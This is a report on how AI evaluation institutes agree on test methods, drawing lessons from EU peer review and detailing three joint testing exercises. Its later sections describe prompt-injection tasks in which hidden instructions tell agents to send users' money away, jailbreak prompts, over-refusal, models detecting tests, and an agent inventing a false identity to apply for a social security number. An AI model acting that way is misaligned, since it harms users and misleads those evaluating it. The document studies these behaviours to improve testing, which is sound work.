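### From the objective to the final check

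The institute in the earlier example wants to know how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory instructions. Following the guide, it first writes down why. It might be comparing several models, or assessing whether one of them could help with misuse.

The institute should next define the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. Finding one wrong step in a written procedure is a narrow ability. A high score would not show that the model could plan an experiment or guide a beginner through it, so the institute should state these limits before it sees any results.

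The institute then looks for a suitable benchmark. It checks how hard and varied the questions are, whether there are enough of them, and whether the model might have seen the answers in training. It should also watch for saturation, which is when the best models all score so highly that the benchmark no longer shows which is better.

At this stage the institute also has to decide whether software should grade the answers. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy to score. For example, an institute that wants to know whether a model can explain how to fix a faulty step might instead test whether it can name the step, because a program can check that. The same problem arises when jobs are counted because their quality is hard to measure.

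The protocol then sets out all the practical choices, from the wording of the prompt to the scoring. As in the earlier example, the institute divides the questions into three sets: an exploratory set of 2 to 5 questions, a tuning set with 70–80% of the questions and a final set with 20–30%. The testers should not look at the final set while tuning. The percentages are a starting point, since a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

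The institute tries the test on a few questions before the full run. It keeps complete logs of what the model and any judge model produced, and records the model version, provider, code and every setting. It numbers each version of the test so that anyone can trace a score to the version that produced it.

Debugging means looking for reasons a score could be wrong. The model may have looked up the answers online, refused harmless questions, or behaved differently because it detected the test. The provider may also have served a weakened version of the model. The Network recommends reading transcripts, particularly of failures, and reporting any sign that the model detected the test.

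Evaluators should check for a weakened model by comparing its results on the exploratory set with its developer's published scores. But the set has only five questions, so each answer moves the score by 20 percentage points and the check would catch only a severe fault.

### Would two institutes get the same score?

Two institutes could follow every step of this guide and still get different scores, because most of its clauses require them to make choices consistently or document them, but don't specify what to choose.

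| Choice | What evaluators should do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Pick one that fits the objective | Which benchmark |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria and grader for all the models they compare | Which criteria and which grader |
| Final questions | Keep them separate from the tuning questions | Which questions, unless the benchmark comes already divided |
| Prompts and reasoning effort | Fit them to the objective and record them | The prompts and the level of effort |
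| Access to the model | Record the provider and justify leaving safeguards on or off | Which provider, and whether safeguards are on |
| Repeated attempts | Let the model try each question several times | How many times, and how to combine the results |

The scoring clause is the strictest, but it is meant for comparisons between models, versions or points in time, not between institutes. If one institute graded every model with a lenient rubric and another used a severe one, each would rank the models soundly, but their scores for the same model would differ.

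Two institutes can also get different scores because they divide the questions differently. If each randomly picks 46 final questions from the same 200, the two sets will share only about 11 questions on average. If the model gets 120 of the 200 right and gives both institutes identical answers, their scores will still differ by at least ten percentage points a little more than a quarter of the time. A benchmark with a published split would remove this difference.

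How an institute combines repeated attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and each institute lets it try three times. An institute that reports the average will get about 60%. If it counts a question as solved when at least two attempts succeed, it will get about 65%. If one success is enough, it will get about 94%. All three methods are legitimate, and the Network asks evaluators to choose the one that suits their purpose and document their choice.

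The record-keeping clauses would do the most to make institutes' scores converge, although they prescribe no particular test. An institute that has another's questions, code, prompts and settings can rerun the test, and if it uses the same provider, any remaining difference in scores should be mostly chance. But evaluators have to share these records, and the Canadian essay explains why they may not want to publish all of them. Repeating another institute's work could therefore be hardest in the areas that worry governments most, unless the institutes exchange the material privately.

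### Can agreement keep pace with AI?

The Network took seven months to get from the San Diego meeting to the July guidance, which is not slow for international cooperation. The EU took nine months to agree on the Laeken indicators. But agreed measures stay useful for less time in AI than in social policy. The at-risk-of-poverty rate, agreed in 2001, was still good enough to form part of the EU's poverty target for 2020. An AI benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score highly on it.

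Suppose the Network spent seven months agreeing on how to use a benchmark on which the best model initially scored 40%. If the best score rose by one percentage point a month, it would reach 47%, and the benchmark could remain useful for years. At eight points a month, it would reach 96%, and the Network would reach agreement just as the benchmark stopped distinguishing between the best models.

A benchmark can also lose its value if its questions leak. Models trained on leaked questions may score higher than they would on new ones, and the July guidance notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. Ten members would find it harder than a single institute to keep a benchmark private, so a common test could have a shorter useful life.

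Both problems give the Network a reason to agree on procedures rather than particular benchmarks. Advice to define what a test is meant to measure, or to keep its logs, will still make sense when today's benchmarks are useless. But institutes that follow the same procedures can still get different scores, so agreeing on procedures does less to make results match than agreeing on benchmarks would.

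The EU's experience suggests that institutes could update their benchmarks and still keep scores fairly comparable over time. The EU's indicators sub-group continued to meet after 2001 and revised the indicators as gaps appeared. When the household survey changed, statisticians had to work out whether they could connect the old series to the new one, and institutes would face the same problem when replacing a benchmark. A standing group of institutes could choose a few benchmarks with fixed questions and settings, and replace each one before it saturates. It could keep later scores comparable with earlier ones by running the old and new benchmarks on the same models during the changeover.

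Agents are the priority for the next round of guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and they will make agreement harder. Two institutes testing an agent have to agree on everything in the table above, and also on which tools the agent can use, what software runs it, and how isolated its test environment is. For now, the Network refers evaluators to the American draft and to outside work, such as an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

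## Learning from peer review in EU employment and social policy

A government could see from common indicators that its neighbours had less unemployment or poverty, but not how they had achieved this. So the EU organised seminars at which officials examined one another's policies. The employment seminars began in 1999 and became part of a larger Mutual Learning Programme in 2005. The social policy seminars, introduced in 2004, followed the same model. Each seminar deals with a single policy, unlike the Council's examination of national reports, which is also called peer review.

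### From proposal to report

Sabato (2012) describes the employment reviews in *The Peer-Review Meetings in the European Employment Strategy*, using official documents and six interviews with people involved. A government that wanted to host a review first described its policy in one or two pages, ideally with evaluation results. The Commission chose the policies for the year and let up to twelve other countries take part in each review. Participation was voluntary, but a Commission official told Sabato that it often took "gentle persuasion". Some countries attended as a favour to a host that had trouble filling its places.

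Before the meeting, an independent expert from the host country wrote a paper of up to 15 pages on how the policy worked, what had gone wrong and whether other countries could use it. Experts from the visiting countries each replied in up to five pages, comparing the policy with the situation at home.

At the meeting, the host's expert and officials presented the policy, and a Commission official explained how it fitted into EU plans. The visitors then saw the policy in practice and could talk to staff and clients. They asked more detailed questions in small groups, and finally everyone discussed which parts of the policy might work elsewhere. The consultants who ran the meeting sent out a short summary a week later and a full one within four weeks, and both went on a public website.

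The visiting countries sent civil servants and independent experts, but no politicians. The civil servants could rarely change a policy themselves, but they could argue for an idea at home, and the Commission encouraged them to pass the summaries on to colleagues. Sabato therefore distinguishes between acquiring knowledge and using it. A ministry learns from a review only when the knowledge its officials gain there reaches people who can influence its decisions.

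### Ireland's Social Inclusion Forum

A social policy peer review in Ireland on 15 and 16 November 2007 shows what a good meeting could lead to. It examined the Social Inclusion Forum, where the government discussed its anti-poverty policy with voluntary organisations and people living in poverty. Researchers later interviewed 20 people about the review. Sebastiano Sabato and Bart Vanhercke describe it in the European Commission's *Host Country Assessment* (2012).

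The Irish ministry considered the forum a good practice, but it had already organised three and knew some of their weaknesses. Officials from seven other countries came, each with an independent expert, often from a non-governmental organisation. They attended the forum itself instead of making an ordinary site visit.

On the first day, the Irish officials mostly defended the forum. By the second day, after the visitors had seen the forum and everyone had had dinner together, the hosts were more open to criticism, and the visitors spoke more freely but also thought better of the forum. The harshest comments came from a representative of ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty organisation, who said that some Irish civil servants looked down on people in poverty. Other visitors strongly disagreed. One of the review's main conclusions was that nobody had independently evaluated whether the forum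 affected policy.

At the next forum, in 2008, the organisers shortened the opening speeches to leave more time for workshops. They also told participants more about what had happened to the previous forum's proposals. The researchers credit the review with improving the forum's organisation, but call the effect very modest. Budget cuts during the economic crisis then had a much bigger effect, reducing the forum from a full day to half a day. Of the ten reviews they studied, the researchers found a thorough follow-up evaluation only in Norway, so the main gap the visitors had identified in Ireland apparently remained.

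EU documents also drew on the review. In early 2008 the Commission referred governments to the review's conclusions in its guidance on national reports, and a 2010 study of public participation used variables that the review's main expert had proposed. This shows that people in Brussels read the results, but not that any government gave people in poverty more influence.

### Learning about one's own policy

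The Irish review was one of ten from 2004 to 2010 that two research institutes followed up for the Commission. *Analysis and Follow-up of Mutual Learning in the Context of Peer Review* (2012), by the Public Policy and Management Institute and the European Social Observatory, summarises the results. The researchers conducted 171 interviews, 106 about the host countries and 65 about the visiting countries. They found that only two hosts, Ireland and Norway, had improved the policy under review as a result. Norwegian officials paid more attention to neglected parts of a programme for people who struggled to find work.

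More often, hosts saw their own policy differently after explaining it to outsiders, which the researchers call a mirror effect. In 2004 the United Kingdom presented its programme for people sleeping on the streets as a success, with plenty of supporting data, but the visitors questioned how British officials had measured the problem. Visitors experienced the effect too, and some realised only during the discussion that their own country was doing something well.

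A host country may change its policy after a peer review for other reasons, or may have decided on the change beforehand. The four cases below, all from the European Commission's assessment, show that a policy change after a review is weak evidence that the review caused it.

| Host and policy | What visitors questioned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2004: people sleeping on the streets | The targets and the use of coercion | A broader strategy on homelessness, which by some accounts relied more on coercion |
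| Czech Republic, 2005: social work in deprived neighbourhoods | The lack of systematic evaluation | The programme added evaluation tools |
| Spain, 2007: work against discrimination | Whether the programme went beyond employment | Spain renewed it with minor changes, as it had decided before the meeting |
| Norway, 2009: people far from the job market | The level of benefits and the drop-out rate | A 2011 evaluation found more emphasis on employment |

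The Czech change matches the visitors' advice most closely, but the researchers did not count it among the improvements they credited to the reviews. In the British case, policy seems to have moved further from what the critics wanted.

### Learning from other countries

A review can also give visitors an idea to take home. The researchers found that this changed policy or practice in four of their ten cases. All four countries adopted a procedure, such as a way of organising or running a programme, and three already had something similar to the host's programme. Lefresne (2006), in *The peer review procedure*, asks whether anyone can isolate a good practice and transfer it to another country. These cases suggest that procedures can be transferred, at least between countries whose programmes are already similar.

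The researchers found four transfers in ten reviews, but they looked closely at only one visiting country per review. According to the European Commission's *Peer Country Assessment* (2012), they deliberately chose countries where there were signs of learning. An average of about seven countries visited each host, so the four known transfers came from around 70 national delegations, or about 6%. The real share may be higher, because the researchers could have missed some transfers, but nothing suggests that it was close to 40%.

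Individual success stories also need checking. The researchers' summary links Hungary's Sure Start programme for young children to a 2006 review of the British original. But according to their report on the visiting countries, Hungary had been running a pilot since 2004, after its ministry worked with the British embassy. The review may have helped Hungary develop the programme, but it cannot have been the source of the idea.

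Participants often intended to use what they had learned. In the 58 social reviews held by the end of 2010, countries clearly said around 10 to 20 times a year that they would use or transfer an idea. Many also mentioned obstacles, such as a lack of money or a different division of powers between national and local government. Fewer than half of the participants who answered a survey thought the review had contributed to debate in their own country.

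Meager (2010), in *Peer reviews in EU social protection and social inclusion*, reports that participants rated the learning value of the reviews very highly. Evaluators who contacted participants again at least six months later found some further visits between officials and an occasional new policy that drew on a review. Meager's institute helped to run the reviews as well as evaluate them, so it had an interest in a good result, but Meager claims only occasional effects on policy and says it is very difficult to show that a review caused them.

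### Learning how to present a policy

Some governments hosted a review mainly to show off. The researchers saw this motive to some degree in eight of the ten cases, usually alongside others. The Czech government was under pressure from the EU over the exclusion of Roma people and wanted to show that it was acting. Sweden's new centre-right government took visitors to a municipality that already used its model of care for the elderly, which also helped to justify the model at home. Belgium wanted to get minimum incomes onto the EU's agenda.

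A host with such aims can learn which arguments impress other governments without learning how to improve its policy. Spain's review came closest to this. A few months earlier, the Commission had formally warned Spain that it had not correctly transposed two EU directives on equal treatment. At the meeting, the Spanish delegation stressed how well it managed its programme and tried to avoid discussing discrimination. The expert who was supposed to write the main discussion paper had resigned after being given unclear instructions and too little time, and had not felt completely free to give an opinion.

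However, hosts who meant to teach sometimes learned something too. The Swedish officials were convinced of their own approach, but took a strong interest when their visitors described the Dutch system of personal budgets. Governments also seem to have become less interested in showing off over time. The researchers describe the later meetings as closer to brainstorming, with no country claiming to have the answer, though they base this on a small sample.

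### Why lessons stayed with the participants

The first studies of the employment reviews found that few people outside the meetings learned from them. Casey and Gold (2005) interviewed officials, independent experts, and representatives of employers and trade unions about the reviews of 1999 to 2001. They concluded that participants learned from the reviews, but that the reviews involved a narrow circle of specialists and had hardly any impact on governments.

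The later social reviews had the same problem. The researchers found no formal channels for spreading the results within ministries. Officials usually just told their colleagues about the meeting, and a visiting country made a wider effort in only two cases. Participants changed jobs very often, so a ministry could lose what they had learned. Neither the hosts nor the Commission followed up the reviews, though the Commission tried once and found that governments were not interested. Later reviews of the same subject did not systematically use the results of earlier ones.

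In *The Open Method of Co-ordination and the Analysis of Mutual Learning Processes*, Nedergaard (2005) found a further obstacle while observing the Employment Committee, which normally met four times a year. Many of its members were senior officials from their ministries' international departments. They could become experts on European employment policy but had little contact with the people who ran employment policy at home, such as those who organised training for the unemployed. They also came with instructions from their ministers and spent much of their time arguing over the wording of documents.

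Nedergaard nevertheless thinks that interviews and surveys underestimate learning, because people pick up ideas without remembering where they came from. Answers to a 2003 survey of the committee's members suggested that Denmark and the Netherlands had learned nothing from the employment strategy, and that France, Finland and Sweden had learned a relatively large amount. Nedergaard would rather study how the language of national debates changed, for instance from fighting unemployment to increasing the labour supply. Because this happened in many countries at about the same time, he attributes at least part of the change to the strategy.

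Forgetting is a problem for interviews, but studying language has problems too. Governments could have picked up the same phrases from the OECD, and a minister can use a new phrase without changing anything. The researchers who studied the social reviews used a stricter test. They checked claims that a review had led to a reform by looking for a link between the people who had attended and the people in charge of the reform, and if someone insisted that a review had had no effect, they asked others to confirm it. This is better evidence than a single interview, though some of the meetings had taken place seven years earlier.

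Knowledge that stays among a few officials can still be useful to a government. According to Vanhercke and Lelie, most governments wanted to revive the social process in 2011 because social affairs ministers needed its analysis to argue against colleagues in Brussels who saw pensions and health care mainly as costs. Both had first-hand knowledge of the process, Vanhercke as an adviser to a Belgian minister and Lelie as an official seconded to the Commission. Their explanation is plausible, but it concerns the method's value in EU negotiations more than its effect on domestic policy.

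### Employment agencies compare their work

Public employment services are the agencies that help people find jobs and employers find staff. Since 2014 they have compared their work through the European Network of Public Employment Services. These comparisons cover how an entire agency works, whereas each seminar covers one policy.

An agency first assesses its own work, such as how it sets targets, works out what each job seeker needs and deals with employers. A team that includes staff from other agencies then visits, makes its own assessment and recommends improvements. The network also collects performance data, such as how many people leave unemployment for a job and how satisfied clients are. It calls the combination "benchlearning", from benchmarking and learning.

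The visit matters because the data can mislead. Suppose one agency finds work for 60% of its clients within a year and another for 50%. If the first agency's region has twice as many vacancies, the second may well be doing the better job. Staff who assess their own agency know it well but may judge it too kindly. Visitors who do the same job elsewhere can check both the data and the self-assessment.

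These employment agencies resemble AI safety institutes more closely than ministries do. A ministry has to balance competing political goals and often needs parliament to change a law. The agencies mostly carry out similar tasks and can change many of their working methods themselves. A manager who sees a better way to interview job seekers can try it in one office the next month, and staff at an AI institute could try another institute's scoring method even sooner. Staff in both kinds of organisation are therefore more likely than ministry officials to be able to use what they learn.

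The comparison fails on legal grounds because the employment network was set up by a binding decision and the AI institutes' Network has no such basis. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the decision and later extended it to the end of 2027. It defines what the employment network should compare and requires each member state to appoint a senior manager from its employment service to the board. *The political economy of public employment services* (Nunn and Morgan, 2018) also describes these services as part of both EU and national labour market policy. An employment agency can also open its offices to visitors more easily than an AI institute, which may have to protect sensitive tests and companies' models.

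### Conditions for learning

The ten social reviews provide the most detailed evidence on which conditions help participants learn. Much of that evidence is participants' opinion, and nobody ran the same review in two different ways, so these conditions are well-informed suggestions, not proven causes.

Meetings clearly went better when countries and organisers had prepared. Some visiting countries sent short or superficial papers, sent them late or sent none, and participants then lost meeting time on basic information. The host, the Commission and the consultants also had to agree on the purpose beforehand. In Slovakia in 2008, the aims were unclear and participants arrived with different expectations.

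Reviews seem to have worked best with about 30 participants. Spain's had 46, and the organisers dropped some planned sessions. Site visits helped because they let participants check what the host had told them. They were popular in seven of the eight reviews that included them. Meals and coffee breaks also helped, since officials criticised one another more openly once they knew each other.

Peer review needs someone to raise awkward questions. Government officials avoided attacking one another directly, and one told Sabato that they tried to be "urbane and polite". Representatives of non-governmental organisations often made the most critical remarks, and other participants valued them for it. A host country can also invite criticism. Norway chose an expert who had helped evaluate its programme and asked her to present the weaknesses as well as the strengths.

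The best mix of countries for a review depends on the goal. Participants often got new ideas from countries very unlike their own. In the Swedish review, for example, Portugal prompted a discussion of care by families, which the others would probably have overlooked. But countries found it easier to adopt a practice from a host whose programmes resembled theirs. Reviews also worked poorly when most of the visiting countries had one type of welfare state and the host had another.

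In the cases where a country adopted something, the meeting had included someone who could recognise a useful solution, wanted to promote it and had enough influence at home to do so. The researchers found no formal reporting channels, so they could not test whether these would also have helped.

Countries were also much more motivated to learn when they were already working on a reform. The researchers therefore recommended setting money aside for short-notice reviews early in a reform, while a government can still change its plans. An AI institute would likewise get more from its peers' advice while it is still designing a test than after it has published the results.

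## Learning from joint tests of AI models

AI institutes can repeat one another's tests to see whether they get the same result, whereas officials at an EU peer review could question the host's policy but not run it themselves. The Network has published three joint testing exercises, in which several members tested the same AI models to compare and improve their methods. All of the models are now old, so their scores are useful mainly as evidence about testing.

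| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four, which the report does not name |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, cybersecurity |

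### Three institutes test one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Their experts met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. They ran the tests with two software tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the British institute's Inspect, partly to find out how well such tools work together.

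All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The members knew that both tests were probably saturated but used them because they wanted to practise testing together. The American institute also ran the MMMLU benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

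On GSM8K, the institutes got different scores even though they seemed to have agreed on a method. Singapore's score was 89.9%, while the British institute got 94.8% and the American one 96.4%. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples.

The three teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in output parsing and token limits. Output parsing is the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the program looks for a number at the end and the model adds a closing remark, the program can mark a correct answer wrong. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and if the limit on them is too low, the model is cut off before it reaches an answer. After the teams fixed these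 problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap between the institutes' highest and lowest scores on the same model and questions shrank from 6.5 to 1.6 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence so far that cooperation made their results converge. Evaluators of the EU's open method of coordination never had such a comparison.

### Why debugging could not settle the reading test

The scores on SQuAD2.0 also differed, but here the institutes had written different prompts on purpose to see how much it mattered.

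| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes wanted to know whether the model could solve the problems if it was allowed to reason. When the model wrote a correct answer and the scoring program missed it, anyone who read the transcript could see that the score was wrong, and the institutes could correct it without any of them giving up a preference.

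The institutes have to agree on what a score is for before they can agree on the score itself. On the reading test, the British institute measured how the model reads with basic instructions and no examples, while the American institute measured how it reads after someone has worked on the prompt. No transcript could show which score was right, because they suit different purposes. A government worried about misuse would want the American figure, since a determined user will also work on the prompt, but a library planning to offer the model to its visitors might learn more from the British one.

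Whether a setting is an error or a deliberate choice also depends on the test's purpose. An institute might set a low token limit to find out how a model performs when long answers would cost too much, and an unfinished answer would then be a fair failure. In the November exercise, the low limit was an error because the test was supposed to let the model finish its reasoning.

The choice of prompt matters more because of how SQuAD2.0 is scored. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the answer key) with recall (how much of the key is in the model's answer). If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris in France", recall is perfect but precision is one third, so the answer scores 50%. An instruction to answer as briefly as possible could therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

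The three results do not show which part of the prompt mattered most. As far as the report describes them, the British and Singaporean set-ups differ only in the four worked examples, which may account for the 4.2-point gap between their scores. But the American institute changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to its 9.4-point lead over the British score.

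The institutes responded by reporting how performance varied across prompts. A range from 73.3 to 82.7 is more informative than any single score, and members with different purposes can all accept it. However, they can still base their decisions on different ends of the range.

### Do 94.8% and 96.4% agree?

Even after the debugging, the British institute reported a GSM8K score of 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American institute reported 96.4 ± 0.5. Whether these scores are compatible depends first on what the margins mean, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not explain.

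Each published margin is one standard error, which measures how far a score would typically vary from one sample of similar questions to another. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.61 percentage points, for the British score and 0.51 for the American score. Both match the published margins.

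The 95% intervals are about twice as wide as the reported margins, running from 93.6 to 96.0 for one score and from 95.4 to 97.4 for the other. A reader who mistook the margins for 95% intervals would conclude that the scores clearly disagree, because one range ends at 95.4 and the other starts at 95.9. The actual 95% intervals overlap, but this does not settle whether the scores disagree, because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly.

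The better test compares the difference between the scores with its standard error. The scores are 1.6 points apart, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.61² + 0.51²), or 0.80 points, so the gap is two standard errors. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. That is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and rounding the scores to one decimal place is enough to move the result to either side of it. Singapore's original score, by contrast, was nearly seven standard errors below the American one, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

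Both institutes used the same questions, but this calculation treats their scores as if each had drawn its own. If the benchmark contained many hard questions, both scores would fall, and the difference between them would hardly change. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the questions on which the model's results differed between the institutes.

Judging by the scores, the model missed about 69 questions in the British test and 48 in the American one, a difference of 21. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions the model missed in both tests.

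| Missed in both tests | Missed only in the British test | Missed only in the American test | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 39 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 |

The first row shows roughly what we would expect if the errors in the two tests were unrelated. They were probably related, because the same model answered the same questions and some questions are harder than others. A paired comparison would therefore probably find a small but real difference between the two set-ups. The institutes had exchanged their logs and could have counted the shared errors, but their report gives only the totals.

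A small difference would not be surprising. The report mentions shared worked examples only for the American and Singaporean institutes, whose final scores are 0.2 points apart. A gap of 1.6 points on a test of school mathematics does not matter for most purposes, but it would if a government had set a threshold of 95%, because the same model would then pass in one country and fail in the other.

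### Ten languages and a judge model

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part. The members took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The members translated the prompts into nine languages, including French and Telugu, though for some languages they translated only part of the set.

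Singapore ran the prompts through both models in all ten languages using Moonshot. A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes checked its judgments. They judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest.

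The judge model was less reliable than its overall figures suggest. It disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge accepted the warning. In one case, the user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named person. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what kind of hair the test needs. The judge found this acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

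Japan's more detailed figures show how much such disagreements can change a result. The Japanese annotators rejected 81 of one model's 400 responses to a set of harmful prompts, but the judge rejected only 41 of those 81. Its verdicts differed from the annotators' in just 10% of cases, yet it missed half of the unacceptable responses. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 10% of the responses were unacceptable, rather than the annotators' 20%.

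The human verdicts were an imperfect standard too. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement. The French annotator thought they were detailed enough to act on, but the English annotator did not. Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed their mind after rereading a response. The Canadian institute's annotator for Cantonese accepted a response that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning. This followed the guidelines, but the annotator doubted that the guidelines were right. Annotators for other languages rejected similar responses.

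Some prompts also meant different things in different countries. One was intended to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death, so a helpful answer would not break the law there. Two institutes could therefore correctly give different grades to the same response to the same prompt.

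These problems had a limited effect on the comparison between languages. When a model's English response and its response in another language received different verdicts, the responses themselves differed in over 80% of cases. However, the annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided. This may have drawn them towards the judge's view, so the reported disagreement may be too low. Japan recommended hiding this information in future.

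Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, to see whether a different computing environment affected the results. This comparison directly tested whether two institutes using the same method would get the same score, but Vij and colleagues do not include it among their main findings.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the smaller, cybersecurity part of the exercise. The British institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Because of the trouble in November, the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand. The British institute ran everything on Inspect, and colleagues in Australia, Singapore, the United States and the European Commission could study the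 logs with the same tool, which the members found saved time.

It also had a drawback that the report does not discuss. In November, three institutes ran the test separately, and the differences in their scores revealed the faulty handling of Singapore's answers. When one institute runs a test with one tool, there is no second score to reveal such an error. Common tools help members converge on a method, but they can also lead all of them to the same wrong result.

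### Testing agents for fraud and data leaks

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the first, which Singapore led, the members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents could use simulated tools, such as an email program or a bank account, so their actions had no real consequences.

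The tasks were of three kinds. Some asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not follow that instruction. The rest were harmless tasks with a risk the user had overlooked. For example, an agent might have to post several messages from a file, one of which contained a password. It passed if it left out the password or asked what to do, but failed if it refused the whole task.

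Human annotators passed the larger agent, Model A, on an average of about 46% of tasks (33% to 57% across languages). The smaller Model B averaged about 23% (14% to 35%). With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of four percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The members also ran each model only once in each language.

The pass rates are also hard to interpret because an agent can pass through incompetence. The Canadian institute found that Model B did better in Farsi than in English on harmless tasks, even when they contained a hidden instruction. It suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, since its tools also failed more often in that language. If so, the agent would become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improved. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for all three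 kinds of task is extremely difficult to interpret and that evaluators should report a separate rate for each kind. Two institutes could arrive at the same overall rate and still disagree about whether it was reassuring.

The simulated tools also caused problems. Some did not work like the real ones, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for technical reasons. In at least seven English cases, the agent seemed to notice that it was in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly.

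### When a judge model is barely better than a fixed verdict

This time, two models acted as judges. Model C disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

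These rates are worse than they look, because the annotators passed only about 35% of responses, averaged over both agents. A judge that failed every response without reading it would therefore have disagreed with them about 35% of the time, which is not much worse than Model D's 28%.

The errors were also large compared with the differences the exercise was meant to measure. Model A passed 57.1% of the 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 15 tasks. A disagreement rate of 23% amounts to about 36 tasks. An institute that relied on a judge model could easily have missed the gap between the languages or found one that did not exist.

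Judges and humans disagreed partly about which tasks were harmful. The judges classified one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. They also disagreed about agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People usually failed these agents for starting, but some judges passed them because they hadn't finished. A clearer rule could settle the second disagreement. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so institutes cannot correct for the bias by making the same adjustment in every language.

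The French institute tried to make the judge's work easier. The original prompt told the judge to identify the type of task before grading the response, although the evaluators already knew the type. The French version dropped this step and told the judge to check whether the agent's tools had worked. The institute tried this version on a different model as a proof of concept, so the test does not show how much the change would have reduced the disagreement.

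### Settings that barely changed the cybersecurity results

The British institute led the second part of the July exercise. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it tested two more agents, Models E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The agents had to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. Each got ten attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time and measured how often the agents succeeded.

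Most of the changes made little difference. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the basic prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% on Intercode and 8.2% on Cybench.

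This seems to contradict the first exercise, whose main lesson was that small differences in method can have a large impact. The two findings are consistent if a setting matters only when it restricts the model. In November, a token limit that was too low cut off the model's reasoning. In July, the agents had stopped benefiting from more tokens well before one million, so raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million could not help them. Removing a tool also restricted the agents only slightly. For example, the institutes took away direct access to the programming language Python but left it installed, and the agents soon found another way to run it.

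The results are also too uncertain to rule out moderate effects. The exercise covered two models, the margins of error were wide, and on Cybench the agents succeeded so rarely that a worse setting could hardly lower their score. The results therefore do not justify leaving these settings out of a common method.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the exception. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% between the lowest and the highest temperature, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that two other settings explain the difference. Model F was restricted to the most likely next tokens, which limited its randomness at any temperature, and Model E was not. Two institutes that agreed only on a temperature could therefore still run different tests.

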